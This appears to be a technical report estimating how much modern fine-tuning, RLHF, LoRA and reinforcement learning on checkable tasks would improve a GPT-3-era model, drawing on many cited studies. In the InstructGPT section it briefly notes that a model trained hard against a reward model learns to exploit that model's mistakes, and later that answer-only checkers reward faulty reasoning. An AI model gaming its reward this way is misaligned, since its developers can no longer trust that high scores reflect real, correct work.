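There are too many possible answers to list, so the sampler repeatedly revises one. It picks a point in the text, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable each version is. With 16 blocks of text and 10 revisions after each block, the sampler generates more than 40 times as many tokens for a full-length answer as ordinary sampling does.

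*Reasoning with Sampling* reports single answers about as good as those from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Later work has mostly tried to make the method more efficient. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the revisions on points where the model is uncertain. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial answers in parallel, with similar accuracy and a 7- to 40-fold speed-up. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) matches reinforcement learning on three benchmarks with less than a tenth of the original method's delay.

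The results don't hold everywhere. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the original method to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME competition problems. On 30 problems from 2025, the method scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for always taking the most likely token. On 90 earlier problems, it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

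No published test of power sampling on a GPT-3-era model seems to exist. The experiments used recent models such as Qwen, whose pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics.

 GPT-3 would probably gain less, because the most probable long texts under an older base model are often repetitive, and sharpening would favour them.

### Scaffolds that expect a newer model

Most of the well-known early scaffolds ran on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 to write and rank its own sub-tasks, Reflexion prompted it to comment on its failed attempts before trying again, and Voyager prompted it to write small programs for playing Minecraft, which were stored for reuse. Davidson and colleagues give no compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for most of these scaffolds, because a model without scaffolding can't do the tasks at all.

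These programs rely on skills that are weak in base GPT-3. The model must follow instructions, write commands in the exact format the program can read, and judge its own work. In Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 scaffold, the model proposes several next steps, rates them, and continues from the best. With this scaffold, GPT-4 solved 74% of puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24, but GPT-3.5 solved only 19%. Small error rates also compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps in a row 82% of the time, but at 90% per step it does so only 12% of the time.

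GPT-3's short context is the other obstacle. Current coding agents keep instructions, tool descriptions, files and the results of earlier commands in context, which can take 100,000 tokens or more. GPT-3's context holds only 2,048 tokens, and the tool descriptions alone could fill it. Eight chain-of-thought examples fit, but the long reasoning that newer models write would often not fit.

A scaffold designed for a short context can get around part of this. Before each action, WebGPT gave GPT-3 a new summary containing the question, the saved quotations and part of the current page, so the model didn't need the full history. But GPT-3 could use the browser well only after OpenAI fine-tuned it.

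## How much did fine-tuning on instructions, preferences and tasks add?

GPT-3 was trained to continue text, so it sometimes continued a request instead of fulfilling it. When OpenAI researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories. In 2022 they trained GPT-3 further on human demonstrations and judgements, using less than 2% of its pretraining compute. People preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but its scores on tests of reading and translation hardly improved. Training on code or exam-style questions raised test scores much more.

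### From demonstrations to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and took most of the prompts from customers of its paid interface.

1. *Supervised instruction tuning.* Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, about 13,000 in all, and GPT-3 learned to predict these answers token by token, as in pretraining.
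2. *Reward model.* For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A 6-billion-parameter model learned to give each answer a score that matched the rankings.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The tuned model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In step 2, the loss for a pair of answers is

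loss = − log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, there is a 73% chance that a contractor prefers it. Ranking nine answers to one prompt gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

The reward model is only a rough guide. It predicted the contractors' choices about 72% of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with one another. A model trained hard against it would learn to exploit its mistakes, so step 3 subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

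reward = score − 0.02 × log(probability of the answer now / probability under the starting model)

If each token of a 100-token answer becomes 1.65 times as likely, the natural logarithm of the answer's probability rises by about 50, and the penalty is 1 point. Contractors gave poor ratings both to a model trained without the penalty and to one trained with a penalty 100 times as large.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

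Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences. On tasks that required using only a given text, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

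The final training run took 60 petaflop/s-days and a supervised run took 4.9, together about 1.8% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues list only 0.31% in their survey, but OpenAI's own figures are the better guide. OpenAI's figures don't include trial runs or the contractors' pay.

Reinforcement learning alone made the model worse at several older tasks. With solved examples in the prompt, the large model's score on SQuAD, a reading test, fell from 69.8 to 52.0, and its score for translating French into English fell from 39.9 to 26.6. OpenAI reduced the damage by mixing ordinary pretraining text into step 3, which doubled the training time. Ouyang and colleagues use the name InstructGPT for the models trained with this mixture. The table compares them with GPT-3, with solved examples in the prompt:

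| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 36.8 |
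| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 58.5 | 54.5 | 61.4 | 76.5 |

Without solved examples, the loss on DROP was much larger, from 27.5 to 15.2 for the 175-billion-parameter model.

### Why this isn't a hundredfold gain in capability

The small InstructGPT won the preference test against a model 135 times its size, but on all five tests in the table it scored well below that model and close to the untuned model of its own size. The gap is even clearer in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), where models had to remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT succeeded 2.5% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time.

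The two kinds of result are consistent because contractors judged whether an answer did what the prompt asked, and GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task. A good prompt fixes part of this without any training. When GPT-3 had one, InstructGPT's win rate against it at 175 billion parameters fell from 85% to 71%, which cuts InstructGPT's advantage in log-odds by about half.

Gains from training on preferences are also hard to express as compute. Ouyang and colleagues point out that making a language model bigger doesn't in itself make it better at following a user's intent. If extra pretraining has almost no effect, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from fine-tuning can be enormous. The survey's CEG of over 3,900 for InstructGPT should be read with this in mind.

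OpenAI's customers still benefited. If a small tuned model writes the product descriptions they want, they save more than 99% of the computation per token, but they can't expect it to match the large model's knowledge or reasoning.

### Instruction tuning on public tasks

Adding written instructions to existing language tests is a cheaper way to get instruction data. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Contractors rated the resulting models about as highly as GPT-3 with a good prompt, but preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. The collections consist largely of questions with short, checkable answers. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming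 made up about 57%.

Two open models of GPT-3's size received the same kind of training in late 2022. Meta made OPT-IML by fine-tuning OPT on about 2,000 language tasks, and BigScience made BLOOMZ by fine-tuning BLOOM on tasks in 46 languages. Each fine-tuning run used roughly 2 billion tokens, about 0.6% of the pretraining total. On 14 standard tasks, with no solved examples in the prompt, OPT-IML was about 7 percentage points more accurate than OPT. With 32 solved examples, the gain at 175 billion parameters was smaller, so examples in the prompt could provide part of the same benefit.

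BLOOMZ could follow instructions in languages that its fine-tuning data didn't cover, if those languages were in BLOOM's pretraining data. But it tended to give very short answers, like those in its fine-tuning tasks, and its score on a programming test fell from about 16% to 12%.

### Codex

Codex models are GPT-3 models that were given a much larger amount of extra training, all of it on code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) measured how much they gained from it. For the largest model, this training took about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the compute used in its pretraining if that covered the usual 300 billion tokens.

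They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. Each requires the model to write a short function, which automated tests then check.

| Model | Parameters | Solved with one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 12 billion | 0% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.4% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% |
| Codex-S, tuned further on correct standalone functions | 12 billion | 37.7% |

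Codex-S solved 77.5% of the problems in at least one of 100 attempts. Without tests to pick out a correct program, choosing the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%.

We can't calculate a sensible CEG for the step from 0% to 28.8%, because all the GPT models that Chen and colleagues tried scored near zero. GPT-J, whose pretraining text was 8% code, is a better baseline. A Codex model with a twentieth of GPT-J's parameters did about as well. This gain comes mostly from choosing the right data, and it applies only to programming.

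Codex also got a small efficiency gain from a change to its vocabulary. GPT-3's vocabulary handles the indentation in code badly, so Chen and colleagues added tokens for runs of spaces. The same code then took about 30% fewer tokens, and so less compute to read and write.

### LoRA made fine-tuning cheaper

Fine-tuning all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 for one task produces another 350 GB of weights. Training needs about 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft, which had licensed GPT-3, reduced both figures for this model.

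LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the old weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

output = Wx + BAx

In GPT-3, the W that produces an attention layer's queries is a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, with 151 million weights. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they have about 98,000 weights. Hu and colleagues corrected two matrices in each of the 96 layers, so they trained 19 million weights, or 0.01% of the model.

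The saved file for each task shrank from 350 GB to about 35 MB, and training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. Hu and colleagues report that accuracy matched or exceeded that of full fine-tuning. After training, engineers can add BA to W, so the adapted model runs exactly as fast as the original.

The saving in training time was much smaller. Throughput rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens a second per GPU, which cuts the time by about a quarter. LoRA leaves almost all the weights fixed, so it skips the arithmetic for working out how to change them, which is about a third of the total. The GPU still has to run every token forward through the whole model and pass the errors back.

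LoRA therefore lets people adapt a model with fewer resources, but it doesn't make the model more capable than ordinary fine-tuning would. It is still widely used, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing number of ready-made LoRA modules available to the public.

### Old and new models after the same preparation

A newer base model usually beats an older one pretrained with the same compute. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) asked how much of that lead comes from training on the kind of task being tested. By late 2023, developers had begun to add instruction data and question-and-answer text to pretraining, or to choose data by its effect on benchmark scores. The model doesn't have to see the test questions, so this isn't cheating, but GPT-J had no such preparation.

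They collected 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The older group includes GPT-J, eight sizes of Pythia, LLaMA and Llama 2. The newer group, trained after November 2023, includes Llama 3 8B, Gemma, Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

score = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is pretraining compute, c is the point where scores rise above guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

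Next they gave all 56 models the same extra training. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or 30 million tokens. For GSM8K it was 600,000 maths problems with solutions, or 200 million tokens. Each model went through the data three times. For GPT-J, training on the maths data took about 0.15% as much compute as pretraining. Afterwards the newer models' lead was close to zero on both tests, because the older models, which had often scored no better than guessing, improved much more than the newer ones.

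Other experiments support the same explanation:

- Fine-tuning only the older models reproduced the gap. A classifier that saw each model's compute and GSM8K score could tell older from newer models 74% of the time. Once the older ones had been tuned, it did little better than chance, at 52.5%.
- On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when the score depended on which full answer the model found most probable. A lead appeared when the questions listed answers A to D and asked for a letter.
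- The lead on MMLU disappeared when its questions were scored by full answers. The older models apparently knew about as much as the newer ones and were worse at picking a letter.

The study also found that extra training can help small models that seem to lack an ability altogether. Without it, models needed about 10²² FLOP of pretraining to score above guessing on MMLU. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they needed only about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a 17-fold reduction.

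Base models may still have made some progress. The lead disappeared on two harder tests, GPQA and MuSR, but it fell by only 19%, to 2.4 points, on MMLU Pro, which offers ten answers per question, and by a third on the hardest problems in the MATH set. Both remaining leads were statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their practice data matched these two tests less well, and cutting MMLU Pro to four answers did reduce the lead to 1.6 points, which is no longer significant. The finding of no difference on GSM8K is also imprecise. One version of the analysis has a standard error of 3.2 points, so it could have missed a real lead of six points.

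Another problem is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated much of the maths data, so the older models were partly learning from stronger models that didn't exist when EleutherAI trained GPT-J. The comparison also holds pretraining compute equal, so it leaves out what users gain when a model takes less compute to run. Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train but needs nearly nine times as much per token to run.

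The evidence for GPT-3 itself is indirect, because the study doesn't include GPT-3, OPT or BLOOM. But instruction tuning had a similar effect on OPT-30B, a larger model of the period. According to Meta's LLaMA paper, OPT-30B scored 26% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, and its instruction-tuned version, OPT-IML, scored 43%.

### Newer recipes on the same base model

Fine-tuning recipes have kept improving since InstructGPT. One often-quoted example is OLMoE, a small open mixture-of-experts model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an Interconnects essay by Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMoE, reports that a second recipe raised the tuned model's average score from 35 to 48 without changing most of the pretraining. The 13 points compare two recipes, so the gain over the base model could be larger. But Lambert counts training on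 selected text at the end of pretraining as part of the recipe, so under the rule used in this report, some of the 13 points may belong to pretraining.

The institute's Tülu 3 recipe (2024) allows a cleaner comparison because it starts from a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model's average benchmark score was 60.4 after instruction tuning, 64.4 after preference tuning, and 64.8 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Its GSM8K scores after the same stages were 76.2%, 84.3% and 87.6%.

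Preference tuning added similar amounts elsewhere. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* describes experiments on Llama 2 13B in which an older set of human preferences raised the average score by 1.3 points and a better set raised it by 2.9. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains on ranked pairs without a separate reward model. Switching to PPO added another 1.2 points. A larger reward model and more reasoning prompts brought no reliable improvement.

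Distillation from a stronger model has produced much larger gains on competition maths, such as Llama 3.1 8B's 40-point improvement on AIME.

In 2024, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, compared an early version of GPT-4 with one that OpenAI had trained further, using sets of practical computer tasks. The later version scored 26 percentage points higher, about the same as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. METR's own improvements to the scaffold and tools added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. In this case, OpenAI's fine-tuning helped more than METR's later improvements, though METR could not see what OpenAI had changed.

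Nobody seems to have published a test of a recipe like Tülu 3 on a GPT-3-era model. Such recipes have also come to use more compute. Interconnects estimated in 2024 that post-training at most leading developers got about half as much compute as the pretraining teams, compared with 1.8% for InstructGPT. The estimate has no published source, and it presumably includes experiments.

### Drawing out old skills or adding new ones

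Whether a modern recipe would help GPT-3 as much as it helps a modern base model depends partly on where the gains come from. The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style to answer in. Lambert thinks "superficial" is wrong, because fine-tuning can greatly improve reasoning as well as style. But he agrees that fine-tuning mostly draws out and strengthens behaviour that the base model already has.

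InstructGPT fits this view well. More than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English, but it learned to follow some instructions in French and to answer questions about code. Thirteen thousand demonstrations can't have taught it French or programming. The MMLU results also fit, since models that score no better than guessing when asked to answer with a letter have still learned many of the answers.

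Codex is an exception because the GPT models it came from had little programming skill to draw out, so the fine-tuning had to add it. Those models solved almost no programming problems, and starting from them gave no better final result than starting from scratch. Every Pythia model failed at competitive programming, even after 10,000 attempts per problem, which suggests that they also had little programming skill to draw out.

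Maths is harder to classify. Supporters of the teaching view cite OpenMathInstruct-2, a 2024 dataset, because scores kept rising as training grew to 14 million examples. Lambert replies in Interconnects that most of the rise came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now achieves more than training on millions of worked solutions did. But the models in such experiments were pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. Lambert also says that the hardest part is knowing whether a skill is entirely new to a model, and that stronger base models are better starting points.

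Both views therefore suggest that the same modern recipe would improve GPT-3 less than it improves recent models, at least in maths and programming. GPT-3 was trained on far less of either subject, so fine-tuning has less existing skill to draw out, and adding the missing skill could take billions of tokens instead of thousands of examples. But GPT-3 could learn to follow instructions and answer in the right format with little extra training, and by 2022 it largely had.

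## Would reinforcement learning on checkable tasks work on a GPT-3-era model?

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks would probably work on a GPT-3-era model, but mainly on problems that the model already solves sometimes. In 2022, researchers more than tripled GPT-J's score on school maths problems by training it on its own correct solutions, although it still solved only about one problem in nine. Nobody seems to have published a test of the methods behind the reasoning models of 2024 and later on a model of GPT-3's size, so this answer is inferred from results on smaller models and newer ones.

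### How the training works

Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as very similar to RLHF, except that a scoring function can replace the reward model. The function returns a positive reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In maths it compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs tests.

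The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, needs a second network to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out. As *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) explains, that network is typically about as large as the model in training, and GRPO replaces it with a comparison among answers to the same question:

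1. The model writes a group of n answers to one question.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward.
3. Each answer receives an advantage, (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose one of eight answers is right and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If seven are right, each right answer gets 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. Rare successes and rare failures therefore both move the weights a lot.

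### When the model learns nothing

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. In the simplified form of GRPO that *SmartThinker* (2026) gives, such a group doesn't change the weights, even though the model had to generate all eight answers.

If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a mixed group is

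1 − (1 − p)^n − p^n

| Chance that one answer is right | Mixed groups, n = 8 | Mixed groups, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |

GPT-J solves about 3% of the GSM8K school maths problems when prompted to reason step by step. If it had that chance on every problem, 22% of groups of 8 attempts would contain both right and wrong answers, as would 87% of groups of 64. The smallest Pythia has a success rate of 0.27% on competition maths, and the same calculation gives 2% and 16%. These figures are upper limits, because in practice a model has a fair chance on some problems and none on others, and larger groups don't help with the problems it has no chance of solving.

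Engineers can start with easier problems, or discard the uniform groups and draw new ones, which saves the compute for the update but not for generating the answers. They can also give partial credit. The Korean-language experiment in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* awarded 2 points for a right answer and 1 for the requested format, and deducted the same amounts for a wrong answer or format. If all the answers in a group are wrong but some follow the format, the model can learn the format from that group, but no maths.

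A model that starts with a low score can improve quickly. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on its training problems rose from 7.1% to 41.3% in the first 50 steps and levelled off at 50% to 54% after about 150. Each step used 128 problems with a group of eight answers for each, so at most 45% of the groups could have been informative at the start. That was enough for Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematics.

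### What reasoning training did for much stronger models

In August 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from reasoning training. They fitted an S-curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute would have been needed to match the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The CEG was about 9 on the science questions of GPQA diamond. Across GPQA, the hardest problems in the MATH set and Mock AIME, an imitation of a maths competition, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10. Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a similar range.

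Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection. It barely helped with guessing where a photograph was taken or with writing fiction, and OpenAI found little gain from an early o1 in personal writing and editing. Scores on most of the other benchmarks rose by more than five percentage points. But benchmarks tend to have short, checkable answers, which favours models trained on such tasks.

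Ho and Berg rightly call parts of their own method suspicious. The trained models also think for longer. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute the gain about equally to training and to longer thinking, which would split a CEG of 10 into two factors of roughly 3. Even the training factor includes the effect of answers being two to three times as long.

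The pairs of models are also partly guesses. OpenAI may have built o3, another reasoning model in the comparison, on GPT-4.1. And if later GPT models had better pretraining algorithms as well as more compute, the curve would overstate the gains from compute alone, which would make the CEG too low.

None of this carries over easily to GPT-3. Two earlier versions of GPT-4o scored about 49% on both GPQA diamond and the hardest MATH problems, so a similar model would start with plenty of groups containing both right and wrong answers. A GPT-3-era model would have to start on much easier problems.

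### Early relatives of the method

The closest test on a model of the period is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. They showed GPT-J a few examples with written reasoning and had it answer thousands of questions the same way. If an answer was right, they kept the reasoning. If it was wrong, they gave GPT-J the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. When that succeeded, they kept the reasoning but removed the hint. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on everything they had kept and repeated the process with the improved model.

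Like RLVR, STaR rewards correct answers, but it discards wrong ones instead of making them less likely. With STaR, GPT-J scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone. GPT-3 scored 73.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. STaR therefore let GPT-J nearly match a model that took over 20 times as much compute to pretrain, so the CEG on this test was roughly 20.

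On GSM8K, which was harder, GPT-J's score rose from 3.1% to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers alone. GPT-2, an older and smaller OpenAI model, could not begin to improve even on plain arithmetic, because it almost never produced a correct chain of reasoning to learn from, much like a group in which every answer is wrong.

Two other projects from 2022 used checkable rewards. Salesforce's CodeRL rewarded a 770-million-parameter code model for passing unit tests. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on its own correct GSM8K solutions, starting from a prompt with solved examples. Using majority voting both before and after training, its error rate fell from about 42% to 24%. This is the best evidence from the period that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works on a large model, though this model had been pretrained on far more text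 relative to its size than GPT-3. About a fifth of the solutions with a correct final answer still contained faulty reasoning, which a program that checks only the answer would reward.

### Weaker base models since 2025

In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), Zeng and colleagues applied GRPO to ten open base models without fine-tuning them first. The oldest was Mistral-7B-v0.1, from September 2023. Training on about 8,000 easy maths problems raised its GSM8K score from 21% to 75%.

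| Base model and year | Training | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 2021 | STaR | 3% | 11% |
| DeepMind 70B, 2022 | Repeated training on its own correct answers | 58%, by majority vote | 76%, by majority vote |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, 2023 | GRPO | 21% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 | GRPO | 40% | 79% |

The gains for Mistral and Llama look larger than they are because the "before" scores come from a plain prompt. Mistral's developers had reported 52% for the same base model, using eight solved examples in the prompt and a vote among eight answers. Reaching 75% with a single answer per question is still a substantial improvement, and the base model had no documented special preparation for reinforcement learning.

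Zeng and colleagues had to adapt the training to weak models. Harder problems made Mistral's training collapse, and strict answer-format requirements held some models back. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) reports less success with the same Mistral model and with Llama 3.1 8B. Both got lower rewards when GRPO started from the base model than when it started after some fine-tuning. The researchers suggest this is probably because base models struggle to follow formatting instructions. They also trained Mistral at a tenth of the learning rate they used for Qwen, which may have slowed it further.

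Reinforcement learning can fail because of the algorithm as well as the model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B scored near zero on graph-colouring puzzles throughout 300 steps of GRPO, but reached about 0.96 with a different rule for updating the weights, sampling 16 answers per question in both cases. On GSM8K, both rules ended at 85% to 87%. If OPT failed to improve in one GRPO run, that would therefore not prove that it can't learn from checkable rewards.

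### What the base model must have learned already

Models of similar size can respond very differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Even before this training, Qwen more often checked its work and backtracked from dead ends.

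Llama matched Qwen if the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of these habits, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. Continued pretraining on mathematical text rich in these habits also worked. This is fairly good news for an old model, because a habit takes less training to teach than a subject does.

Gains on Qwen models should be interpreted cautiously, as the spurious-rewards study by Shao and colleagues (2025) shows. Training with rewards for correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 29 percentage points, but random rewards raised it by 21 and rewards for wrong answers by 24. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so training must have brought out something Qwen could already do. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

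Part of the explanation may be that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, points out that leaked test problems can make spurious rewards as effective as true ones, and that most RLVR research uses models whose training data outsiders can't inspect. An old base model would at least avoid this problem on tests written after its pretraining.

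Results from very small training sets are similar. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), RLVR on a single maths problem, which can't teach a model much mathematics, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score by 17.8 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained less, and its training was unstable.

Experiments that control the pretraining data are more informative than comparisons between companies' models. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mixtures of maths data in which some solutions were short programs and others were prose. During reinforcement learning, the models came to write most of their solutions in one of these formats. The smaller models usually ended up writing programs, but a larger one ended up writing prose, even though its programs had been more accurate at the start.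 Larger models pretrained on only part of the mixture also finished with lower accuracy than one pretrained on all of it.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used a similar design to test a middle stage of training on carefully chosen text. With the same total compute, that stage followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training.

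In *OctoThinker* (2025), Wang and colleagues prepared Llama-3.2-3B for reinforcement learning by training it on about 220 billion further tokens, heavy in mathematics and worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, it roughly matched Qwen2.5-3B. Preparing GPT-3 with the same number of tokens would take 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 73% of the compute used for its original pretraining. Modern developers include this kind of preparation when they train their models. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens and also trained on 100 billion tokens of selected text. Its main reasoning version then learned from 2.3 million reasoning traces written by stronger models before any reinforcement learning.

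Easy problems may not require the full preparation, since Mistral did well on GSM8K without it. For competition maths or programming, a GPT-3-era model would probably need much of it, and it would then be unclear how much of the later gain came from reinforcement learning rather than the preparation.

### Too little room to think?

GPT-3's 2,048-token context would limit the gains more later in training than at the start. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), answers by Qwen base models grew from about 700 tokens to around 1,000 during reinforcement learning, which would fit in that context along with a short question. But training can also make answers longer without making them better. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 2,760 tokens an answer after direct GRPO and scored poorly, and many of those answers would have been too long for GPT-3's context.

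Engineers could penalise long answers or extend the context window. Extending it is harder for GPT-3 than for GPT-J because GPT-3 uses a learned position table. Without an extension, GPT-3 could learn to work through a school problem in a few hundred tokens, but not to try several approaches over tens of thousands of tokens, as some models do.

### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can solve?

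*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems with one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models usually caught up and then solved more.

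A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts, though, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

The replies dispute the measure used and the length of training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that a base model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, especially when it has hundreds of tries. When attempts must also have correct reasoning to count, the trained model stays ahead of the base model. This objection is weaker for programming, where lucky guesses are rare. It also relies on another language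 model to judge the reasoning.

In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on varied tasks. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model failed on every attempt, which suggests that many earlier experiments stopped too soon. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* may reconcile the conflicting results. It found that reinforcement learning extended what its models could do, measured with 128 attempts per problem, only when the training problems were hard for them but still within reach.

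A small change in behaviour can also improve performance a lot. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* attributes the improvement to a few decisions that the base model would not have made. It tested this by having the base model write the answer and substituting the trained model's token only where the two disagreed.

Even if the pessimistic view is right and training only makes rare successes common, GPT-3 could still improve. Its limit would be roughly the share of problems that the base model can solve in many attempts, which for school maths is far above its score with one attempt. In competitive programming, the limit may be close to zero, as it was for Pythia. Training would help little there even if the optimistic view is right, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

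### Models trained only on old text

Some recent models resemble GPT-3-era ones in a useful way, because their developers kept modern text out of pretraining. The largest described so far is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). By the 6N rule, its training took 2 × 10²² FLOP, a little more than GPT-J's. Its developers also trained a twin on modern web text, with the same architecture and compute.

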